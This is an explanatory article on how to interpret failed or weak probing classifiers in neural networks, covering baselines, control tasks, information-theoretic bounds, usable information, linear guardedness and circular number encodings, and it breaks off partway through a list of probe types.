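# Interpreting failed probes and negative results about encoded information

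## What a probe is and what counts as a failure

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher trains a small model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from those numbers alone, such as the tense of a sentence or the colour of a disc on a game board. The activations carry information about the property if the probe predicts it well on new inputs. If the probe predicts badly, the information may be missing, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong activations or the wrong kind of probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey, traces the method to two 2015 studies of word vectors, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Researchers have since applied it to translation systems, image classifiers, protein models and large language models.

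### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream.

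Each activation vector is identified by its layer and token position. A twelve-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 384 residual-stream vectors, one after each layer at each token, and a probe could use any of them. The representation is the vector or vectors the probe takes as input. Most language models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the second word cannot depend on the tenth word.

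### Training and testing a probe

For example, one of the ten probing tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* tests for the tense of a sentence's main verb. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. Half the sentences are in each class. No target verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so memorizing that "walked" is past doesn't help a probe classify "decided".

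To train a linear probe on this task, the researcher runs each sentence through the network and stores the representation, a vector h of d numbers. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout, since the point is to study the network as it is. The probe has one weight for each number in h, plus a constant b, and computes a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A high score s means "past" and a low one means "present". A standard function turns s into a probability. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

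Only the score on held-out sentences counts. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes 8,192 numbers as input and has just 100 labelled examples, so it will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is anything to find. Choosing the best layer by its test score would also inflate the result, though less obviously. *Legible Failures* (2026) avoids this by splitting 600 trials into thirds. It trains the probe on the first third, selects the layer on the second, and reports results from the last.

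### Five choices behind every score

A probe's score depends on both the network and the experimental setup. The researcher chooses what to read from the network, what to predict, what kind of probe to use, how to train it, and what to compare the result with. For example, the probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* predicts how a language model will respond to a prompt in which values conflict, before the model starts to answer.

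| Choice | Tense probe of Conneau and colleagues | Probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | One vector for the whole sentence | Residual stream at the last prompt token, at every fourth layer |
| Property and labels | Past or present main verb, according to a parser | Whether a judging pipeline labels the answer "derails" (42 of 100 cases) |
| Probe family | Multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network | Logistic regression, a linear probe |
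| Data and training | 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences | 100 prompts, with five-fold cross-validation |
| Score and baseline | Accuracy, against guessing, simple word counts and untrained encoders | Balanced accuracy, against 200 reruns with shuffled labels |

Changing any row can change the score even though the network stays the same. The probe family deserves particular scrutiny because researchers often choose it by habit. Linear probes are the usual choice because, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and unlikely to be mistaken for a large network solving the task by itself. But choosing any family means assuming something about how the network stores the property. A linear probe can score highly only if the relation between representation and label is linear, as Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues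 (2021) note in *Does My Representation Capture X?*.

### Three ways to fail

Belinkov imagines an experimenter whose probe scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with, so "the probe failed" can mean three different things.

A probe that scores 50% at telling apart two equally common tenses has done no better than always giving the same answer. This is called failure at chance, and it is the clearest kind of failure. The cause can lie in how the network builds its representation. Conneau and colleagues found that a probe on averaged word vectors scored at chance when it had to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. The average is the same whatever the word order, so no probe could have recovered the order from it. When the classes are uneven, with 42 cases in one and 58 in the other, always naming the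 larger class gives 58% plain accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class.

If the tense probe scores 77%, it is far above chance but still fails to beat a baseline. A simple classifier that sees only word counts, with no access to the network, reaches 77.7%. The classifier does well because sentences tend to keep to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the whole sentence, so the other verbs are a strong clue to the answer. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond what word counts supply.

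Baselines of this sort can be very simple. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares one of its probes with a rule based on length. On 818 reasoning traces, the probe scored 0.429 and the rule 0.446. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the probe did not beat the rule in any of five runs. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests a probe that had to locate an artificial change the researchers had made to a model's activations. In a pretrained model with no change made, the probe scored 14.1% at the longer of two distances, which was already above nominal chance for reasons the researchers could not establish. With strong changes it scored 14.8% and 14.3%. These scores look like a faint signal when compared with chance, but not when compared with the score on the unaltered model.

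The remaining case is a score that beats every baseline but is still too low to support the claim being made. Suppose that in another tense experiment the strongest baseline reached 70% and the probe 80%. That would support the claim that the vector holds some information about tense, but not the claim that one can read the tense of any given sentence from it, since the probe would get one sentence in five wrong. Faulty labels can also lower a score. Conneau and colleagues checked 200 test sentences by hand and estimated that the parser had labelled about 85% correctly, so a probe that recovered the true tense every time would score roughly 85%.

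Researchers choose how well a probe must perform to count as successful, and their criteria differ. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a probe successful when its average test loss falls below some threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) requires, among other things, that a probe do significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) sets numerical thresholds in advance. The right answer must be among the probe's ten best guesses on at least 10% of inputs, and the probe must beat a control by at least five percentage points. The same result could pass under one of these criteria and fail under another, so a report of failure is not very informative unless it includes the threshold.

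### Untrained networks and control tasks

One of the two standard comparisons in the field is the untrained-network baseline, in which the researcher gives the same architecture random weights and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. Such a network has learned nothing, yet probes on it often do well. This is because random layers scramble their input without destroying the information in it, and a probe with enough data can undo much of the scrambling.

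*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper trains probes for positive or negative sentiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test counts how many random copies score at least as well as the trained network. If k of B copies do, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), which cannot fall below about 0.01 for 100 copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

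This result does not show that BERT fails to encode sentiment. A tie with an untrained network means that the probe detected no contribution from training, but the information may still be present. On a companion task, labelling parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and the paper warns against inferring that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives the random layers.

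The other comparison comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself, by memorising which words take which labels. A control task measures its capacity to do so. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as tag 17 wherever it appears. No linguistic knowledge helps here; the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. They then defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, another language model of the period, the results were:

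- linear probe: 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0;
- MLP probe with one hidden layer: 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

The MLP scored a tenth of a point higher but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Other researchers have adapted the random-label control to shortcuts that could inflate their own probes' scores. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could score well from position alone.

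Both comparisons test whether a high score can be trusted, but they are little help in judging a low one. Hewitt and Liang's data show the danger of using the untrained-network comparison to diagnose failure. Linear probes for part of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, while MLP probes scored slightly lower on the second layer than on the untrained network. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. But the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on that layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained case. Detecting a false failure requires a positive control, a test in which the property is known to be present and the probe should find it.

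A probe that succeeds and passes every control still doesn't show whether the network uses the information it decodes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials where a model had answered incorrectly, and the probe recovered the correct answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Harding treats bearing information and using it as separate criteria, and testing for use requires intervening on the activations. The discussion below covers failures to decode.

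### How researchers have read low scores

According to Belinkov's survey, early work tended to take a low score to mean that the property was either not present or not usable. The survey quotes Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that low accuracy suggests the network does not represent the information. It also quotes Yossi Adi and colleagues, who concluded that the property is not encoded, but added in brackets, or at least "not encoded in a useful way".

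Later work qualifies negative results further. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence and says it shows only that a linear probe could not decode the property at the chosen point. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They also list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

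*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that if a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, their representations must differ. If it gives the same output, the representations may still differ, because the probe may have merged them. A linear tense probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so many different representations produce the same output.

The stronger reading is still in use. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) tested ProtMamba, a protein model, with a linear probe and MLPs, and concluded that the representation was "genuinely uninformative" after the linear probe scored 0.498 and the best MLP 0.505, where chance is about 0.5. This is better evidence than a linear probe alone would give, particularly as the result held at every sequence length tested and under two ways of pooling the activations. But it covers only those probes and those pooled activations. Under Harding's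 definition, a representation bears information about a property if and only if someone can find a successful probe for it, and a few failed attempts do not establish that nobody can.

The review's two readings also leave out several possibilities. When a probe fails, the candidates are:

- The representation does not contain the property.
- The representation contains it in a form that the probe family cannot read.
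- The labels divide the cases differently from the network's own categories.
- The network holds the property at another layer or position, or the researcher's summary of the activations has erased it.
- The probe had too few examples, or its training went badly.
- The baseline hides a signal that is really there.

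## What a failure implies mathematically

A successful probe proves that the representation carries information about the property. A short derivation shows how much less a failed probe proves.

### A lower bound and no upper bound

Call the property Y and the representation R. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the network. It is 1 bit for a label with two equally common values, such as the past and present tense in the data of Conneau and colleagues. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty left for an ideal reader, who sees the representation and knows the true probability p(y|r) of every label given every vector. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

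I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

No experimenter knows the true probabilities. A probe supplies its own, q(y|r), and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q(y|r). (Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, so the 0.69 of a fifty-fifty guess becomes exactly 1.) To connect the loss to mutual information, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rewrite −log₂ q as −log₂ p + log₂(p/q) and take the average:

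loss = H(Y|R) + average of log₂ [p(y|r) / q(y|r)]

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore at least H(Y|R), which gives the bound:

I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − loss

Suppose a probe for a balanced binary label has a loss of 0.99 bits. The bound implies that the representation holds at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 bits of information about the label. The true amount could be anywhere from 0.01 bits, if the probe extracted everything, to the full 1 bit, if the loss is entirely the probe's own error. The upper limit is just the label's initial uncertainty, which the researcher knew before training the probe. A worse probe weakens the lower bound. An overconfident probe with a loss of 1.2 bits gives a lower bound of −0.2 bits, which is useless because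 mutual information cannot be negative.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. This goes against the common preference for simple probes. It also means that whenever a probe fails, someone can object that a better one might have succeeded.

### Why more statistics cannot supply the missing bound

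No analysis of the same data can put an upper bound on the mutual information without some assumption about how vectors and labels relate, as an artificial example shows.

Suppose an experiment has 100,000 vectors, and each vector's label depends only on whether each of the same 40 numbers in it is above or below its median. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns, and a single coin toss for each pattern fixes its label. The vector then determines the label completely, so the mutual information between them is almost exactly 1 bit. But if the 40 numbers vary independently, the chance that any two of the 100,000 vectors share a pattern is less than half a percent. When none do, every label in the sample comes from its own coin toss, just as it would if the labels had nothing to do with the vectors.

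A sample from the table world therefore looks the same as a sample from a world with no information. Suppose a method gives an upper bound that is meant to hold for every possible distribution. If it gave a bound well below 1 bit in the world with no information, it would give the same bound in the table world and be wrong, so the only safe bound is 1 bit.

Nobody expects a real network to store tense in a random lookup table, but we can rule this out only by assuming that the relation between vector and label is reasonably simple. That assumption can't be derived from the data.

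The difficulty comes from the number of values the representation can take. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a two-sided interval that holds for any distribution over finitely many values. The required sample size grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of the two variables' values. For the table above, even a loose tolerance of 0.1 on the joint distribution would require about 300 trillion examples, and for truly continuous vectors the formula gives no finite number.

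Lower bounds on mutual information are also limited, but this rarely matters here. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound can grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. This makes it very hard to show that two variables share hundreds of bits. But a binary property carries at most 1 bit, so a modest sample can prove that it is encoded.

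### Why strict absence is rare

A representation strictly lacks a property if their mutual information is zero. For properties of a language model's input, this almost never happens.

Applying a function f to an input X cannot add information about another variable Y, so I(Y;f(X)) ≤ I(Y;X). This is the data processing inequality. If f never maps two inputs to the same output, it can in principle be inverted, and applying the inequality to the inverse shows that f loses no information either, so the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT. Assuming that no two sentences produce the same vectors, they concluded that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves.

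In their own experiment, a probe recovered less information than the known minimum. They compared vectors from a multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. In Turkish, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.03 bits, which the fastText probe reduced to 0.23 bits and the BERT probe to 0.36. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they cannot hold less information about the tags than fastText's, so at least 0.13 bits of the BERT probe's loss must be its own error. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated information was no higher for BERT than for fastText. Taken at face value, those results would mean that BERT had destroyed some of the information, although it demonstrably kept it.

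The assumption of unique vectors now has a proof for the type of network behind most chatbots. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. They proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. The argument has three steps:

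- Fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. The components of a transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic, in mathematical terms) that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero.
- It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. For instance, a single attention head can copy the first token on which they differ into the last position.
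- Random initialisation lands in a set of volume zero with probability zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, so training does not lead there either.

The theorem covers gradient descent with or without mini-batches, but developers usually train with variants such as Adam, so direct tests on released models also matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons, and found no two that coincided at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The threshold for calling two vectors equal was 0.000001. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from one layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position, from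 left to right, until the model reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

A transformer can keep different token sequences apart even though many of its parts discard information. Normalisation, for example, maps many vectors to one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains this by distinguishing two meanings of "invertible". If arbitrary vectors could enter the network, many of them would lead to the same output, so the network is not invertible in the strict sense. But real inputs are sequences of tokens, which occupy isolated points in the space of vectors. The network keeps those points apart, so it is invertible on real inputs.

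Nikolaou and colleagues draw the conclusion that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. For a property that the prompt determines, and a probe on the last token's vector, this is correct. Several kinds of strict absence survive:

- The prompt may leave the property open. No activation computed from a prompt contains the result of a coin that someone tosses afterwards.
- The vector at an early token holds nothing about later words except what the earlier words allow one to guess.
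- A researcher's summary can destroy information that the network kept, as with the averaged word vectors that lost all trace of word order.

The theorem also holds at initialisation, so an untrained transformer's representations carry exactly as much mutual information about a sentence's tense or sentiment as a trained transformer's. Mutual information therefore cannot measure what a network has learned to represent.

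### Usable information

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates the problem with imaginary boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. One box replies with a string of nonsense words, "blep" and "fren", which stand for the true and false values in a solution. Another replies with a serial number, different for every puzzle. A solution can be recovered from either reply, but translating the nonsense words takes almost no work, while the serial number only identifies the puzzle, which must still be solved. In Hewitt's view, a system knows what it makes easier to predict, so the serial-number box knows nothing about the puzzles. A proof that a language model gives each prompt its own vector shows only that the model is at least as good as the serial-number box.

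*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that captures this difference. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break the cipher.

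The definition replaces the ideal reader with a limited one. Let V be the set of functions that the reader may use, which for probing is the probe family. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of V achieves:

H_V(Y|R) = lowest expected value of −log₂ q(y|r), over all q in V

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing and must give one fixed guess. Usable information is the improvement:

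I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Usable information is never negative, because the definition requires the probe family V to include probes that ignore the representation, such as a linear probe with all its weights set to zero. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be far lower if V is smaller. For the intercepted messages and a reader without the key, it is close to zero.

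Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so computation can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, lets an ordinary reader predict more from it. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it matches how a network's layers turn pixels or tokens into features that a simple classifier can use. A layer can therefore contain more usable information than the layer before it, though it can never contain more mutual information.

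"Absent for this probe family" is therefore a meaningful claim. It means that the usable information is zero, which is possible even when the mutual information is 1 bit. Data can also support this claim. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too flexible, the usable information measured on a sample lies within a known distance of the true value. For one family of linear probes that predict a numerical property, with vectors and property values of length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of about 0.16 bits for 100,000 examples at 95% confidence. With 100 examples, the margin is about 5 bits, which is too wide to be informative. Choosing a probe family provides the assumption that was missing in the coin-toss table, since no linear probe can represent such a table.

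The guarantee applies to the best probe in the family, not to a badly trained one. This requirement is easy to meet for linear probes trained with cross-entropy loss, because every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. That isn't assured for an MLP, so a high loss may only mean that training stopped at a poor solution.

Finding zero information with one family of probes also doesn't rule out finding some with a larger family. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from representations, mentions that in the worst case a network could in principle encode a property cryptographically, so that no computationally feasible probe would find it.

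### When every linear probe fails

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe achieves a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. This condition, called linear guardedness, is equivalent to each number in the vector having zero covariance with each label.

A loss is convex if averaging two scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate (one minus accuracy) is not.

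Equal class means make every linear probe useless. A linear score is a weighted sum, so replacing each vector with the mean of its class gives every example the average of its class's original scores. Because the loss is convex in the score, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss. If all the class means are equal, it also gives every example the same score, so the original probe was no better than a constant guess.

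The converse is easiest to see with two classes. Start from the best constant guess, which gives the positive class a probability π equal to its frequency, and ask whether a small change to the weights would help. The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights (in natural-log units) is

π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean vectors of the negative and positive classes. If the means differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. A constant guess can be optimal only if the means are equal.

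So even with unlimited data and perfect training, the failure of a linear probe establishes only that the class means coincide. The classes can still differ in how their vectors spread around that shared mean. For example, the theorem would still apply if one class formed a tight ball and the other a shell around it.

The theorem also implies that any difference between the means gives some linear probe an advantage, though a small difference may yield an improvement too slight to detect in the available sample. The theorem describes the population the examples come from, and in a finite sample the means never coincide exactly.

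### Four points that separate loss from accuracy

A small example of linear guardedness has four points. The representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is the product x₁x₂.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | Label x₁x₂ | Score x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Guess from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 1 | + (right) |
| (1, −1) | − | −1 | − (right) |
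| (−1, 1) | − | −1 | − (right) |
| (−1, −1) | + | −3 | − (wrong) |

The positive points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have mean (0, 0), and the negative points have the same mean. By the theorem, no linear probe can beat a constant guess in expected cross-entropy. Logistic regression fitted to these four points sets both weights and the constant to zero, which gives every point a probability of 0.5. Its loss is exactly 1 bit, so its usable information is zero.

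But the score in the third column is also linear, and it classifies three of the four points correctly. A linear probe can therefore reach 75% accuracy on data where linear usable information is zero. The theorem still holds because the probe's one mistake adds a large log loss. When the standard logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, the loss is 0.45 bits for each correctly classified point and 4.40 bits for the misclassified one. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

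A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. For any linear score, the scores of the two positive points add up to twice the constant b, and so do those of the two negative points. A perfect probe would need one sum to be positive and the other negative.

A probe that can multiply the two numbers recovers the label exactly. The representation therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, all of it usable by quadratic probes and none by linear ones. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses the same layout, with a cluster of points in each quadrant, to show that a linear probe needs little extra power to succeed. One linear classifier can choose among the four quadrants, and a second can then predict the label from that choice.

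A probe can also have perfect accuracy and a loss arbitrarily close to 1 bit. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one that always gives the correct label a probability just over one half. The probe with a loss of 0.99 bits in the example above could be of this kind, because giving the correct label a probability of 0.5035 every time would produce that loss. A fully trained linear probe would not stay in this state, since scaling up its weights would keep lowering the loss. But a probe with a heavy penalty on large weights, or one whose training ended early, might well stay there.

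For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for loss and for accuracy. "The linear probe was at chance" can refer to either. A loss no better than guessing, with enough data and proper training, implies nearly equal class means, but an accuracy of 50% does not strictly imply this, because accuracy depends on the probe's threshold. Accuracy is also erratic when the loss is at chance. On the four points, sampling noise gives a fitted probe small but nonzero weights, and depending on their signs and sizes, it may classify one, two or three of the points correctly. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could see 25%, 50% or 75%, although the usable information is zero each time.

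### When a probe could certify absence

The four-point example illustrates a general limit. A probe can give the same output for different representations, so its failure to find a distinction proves that the distinction is absent only where the probe preserves all the information in the representation. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, published in October 2026, states this as a corollary about pairs of inputs.

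Almost every useful probe discards nearly all the information in its input. The fitted logistic probe in the example gives the same output for all four points. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers does not change its output when the weighted sum stays the same, and the changes that preserve the sum span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. A probe must discard information to isolate one property, so a researcher cannot fix the problem by building a better probe.

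Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors in a language model. A probe that gave a distinct output for each representation would therefore report a difference for every pair of prompts. Together, the corollary and the invertibility theorem rule out certifying the strict absence of a distinction between two prompts. A claim of absence can still be made relative to a probe family, if there is enough data to estimate the information usable by that family.

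The corollary is about distinguishing inputs, which is a weaker condition than encoding a property. Two sentences in different tenses may have different vectors only because their words differ, so separating one past-tense sentence from one present-tense sentence is not evidence that a network sorts sentences by tense.

### Arguing from behaviour to presence

Since a failed probe cannot prove that hidden states lack information about a property, it helps to look at the model's output, which can prove that they have it. A model computes its output from its hidden states, so by the data processing inequality the output cannot hold more information about a property than those states do. *LEACE* uses this argument to show that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it.

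If a model answers a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with errors equally common on both sides, its answers carry 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer. The activations that produce them must carry at least as much. If a probe on those activations has a loss of 0.99 bits, at least 0.52 bits of that loss come from the probe's own error. Similarly, a network that reliably outputs legal moves in the board game Othello must have information about the discs on the board.

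For properties that the prompt determines, invertibility already guarantees the mutual information, and the model's correct answers are evidence that the information is also usable. The layers between the probed activations and the output are a function that turns those activations into correct answers, so usable information is positive for any family that contains this function. The function may be very complicated when the activations come from early in the network, but it is nearly linear at the end, because a standard language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in its final, normalised vector. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no" token, the difference between the two scores is a linear probe that is as accurate as the model's choice between them. A trained linear probe that does much worse on that same vector must have a problem with its data,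 training or labels.

The argument does not show where in the network the information is. The inequality applies only to a set of activations through which everything relevant to the answer passes. All the residual-stream vectors at one layer together form such a set, but a single vector usually does not. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that only the final vector at the last token determines the next token directly, and that earlier vectors matter through their effect on it. Ten layers earlier, the relevant information may still be at another token, with an attention head copying it over only later. A correct answer is therefore compatible with a failed probe at almost any single layer and position before the last. It is also compatible with failure at every position in the prompt if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the model may compute the property only while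 writing.

A correct answer may also come from a correlate of the property. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe that saw only the word, without its sentence, reduced that to 0.39. A model could tag most words correctly by recalling each word's usual tag, without analyzing the sentence. The data processing inequality still holds, since the word's identity is informative about the tag. But it proves only that the activations contain something statistically related to the property, which may not predict the property in data where that correlation is absent.

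To separate them, Pimentel and colleagues measure gain, the information that the representation holds about the property beyond what the correlate supplies, which equals the mutual information between representation and property with the correlate held fixed. The same idea applies to behaviour. On the tense task, a model that followed the majority tense of each sentence would be right on 95.2% of the test sentences, so only the remaining 4.8%, about 480 sentences, can distinguish the two explanations. *What Lies Beyond Perception* gives the corresponding rule for pairs, that a model must distinguish two inputs if it answers both correctly and no single answer is right for both. If the two sentences also have the same majority tense, the model cannot be using that majority to distinguish them.

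## Information encoded in a form the probe cannot read

A linear probe works well when a property corresponds to a direction in the activations, so that moving along that direction raises the probe's score. It can miss some or all of a property if the property's values lie on a circle, if it depends on a product of features, or if it is a relation between two vectors that neither encodes alone. In each case, the representation may still determine the property completely.

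### Values on a circle

Suppose a network stores the digits 0 to 9 at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. Digit n lies at the angle θ = 2πn/10, and the representation consists of two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Every digit has its own point, so no information is missing. A researcher now fits a linear regression, which estimates n as a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant. The best possible fit is

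estimate = 4.5 − cos θ − 3.08 sin θ

The probe estimates 1.88 for both the digits 1 and 3, and 3.5 for both 0 and 4. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.80 with the true digits, which looks like success, but rounding them to whole numbers gives the right digit at most one time in ten, no better than guessing.

A linear classifier with separate weights for each digit can recover the digit. If the weights for digit k are the coordinates of that digit's point on the circle, at angle θₖ, then the score for k is cos(θ − θₖ), which is highest when k is the correct digit. The regression fails only because its output must increase steadily in one direction, while the digits are arranged in a circle.

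Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model 800 additions of three-digit numbers and trained probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict the first digit of its answer. Linear regression did poorly at every layer, but logistic regression with one set of weights per digit, an MLP with 512 hidden units and a "circular" probe all levelled off at around 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. The circular probe uses only two weight vectors to project the activations onto a plane, where the angle of the resulting point gives the digit.

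No linear classifier can read some properties of a circular code. For example, when the digits 0 to 9 are arranged in order around a circle, odd and even digits alternate, so no straight line separates them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tests this pattern with 2N points on a circle, labeled alternately. For every N from 2 to 8, a polynomial probe of degree N succeeded, while one of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit its training points. Separating odd from even digits on the ten-digit circle (N = 5) would therefore take a polynomial of degree 5.

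A network can make it easier to tell whether a number is odd or even by storing the number on several circles, because a component that repeats every two numbers gives the answer directly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports such components in a Llama model, with periods including 2, 5, 10 and 20. The probes for each period are two ordinary linear regressions, one trained to predict a sine and the other a cosine.

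Number embeddings can contain a periodic pattern that a probe cannot use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares the strength of the periodic components in number embeddings with a probe's accuracy at naming the remainder when the number is divided by the period. In an LSTM, an older type of language network, the periodic components were clear, but numbers with the same remainder varied so much in other ways that the groups for different remainders overlapped.

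### Numbers on a straight line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) asked whether Llama 2 and Mistral models encode the values of the numbers they add. They wrote 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number from the residual stream.

The estimates correlated strongly with the true values at all layers, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. Both results can hold because the logarithms run from about 3 to 33, and an error of 1% is only 0.014 on that scale. If a probe's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would explain more than 99.9% of the variance, but only about one estimate in nine would fall within 1%.

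Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might use a nonlinear code that their linear probe could not read, or that the code itself might be imprecise. To test the first explanation, they trained an MLP probe with 256 hidden units. It had no clear advantage over the linear probe, so they concluded that the code was linear or nearly so. The remaining explanation, imprecision, would also account for why models make mistakes in arithmetic.

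### A probe built for waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) challenged this view in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They studied input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has a single token, and so exactly one embedding, for every integer from 0 to 999. An ordinary classifier does not work here because, if the only vector for 573 is in the test set, it has no example of 573 to learn from.

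They therefore needed probes that could name a number absent from the training data, and compared four. Writing x for the embedding, these are:

- linear: a·x + b, rounded to the nearest integer;
- logarithmic: exp(a·x + b) − 1, rounded in the same way;
- binary: each candidate n gets the score (W_out bₙ)·(W_in x), where bₙ lists the binary digits of n;
- sinusoidal: each candidate n gets the score (W_out sₙ)·(W_in x), where sₙ lists sines and cosines of n at fixed frequencies.

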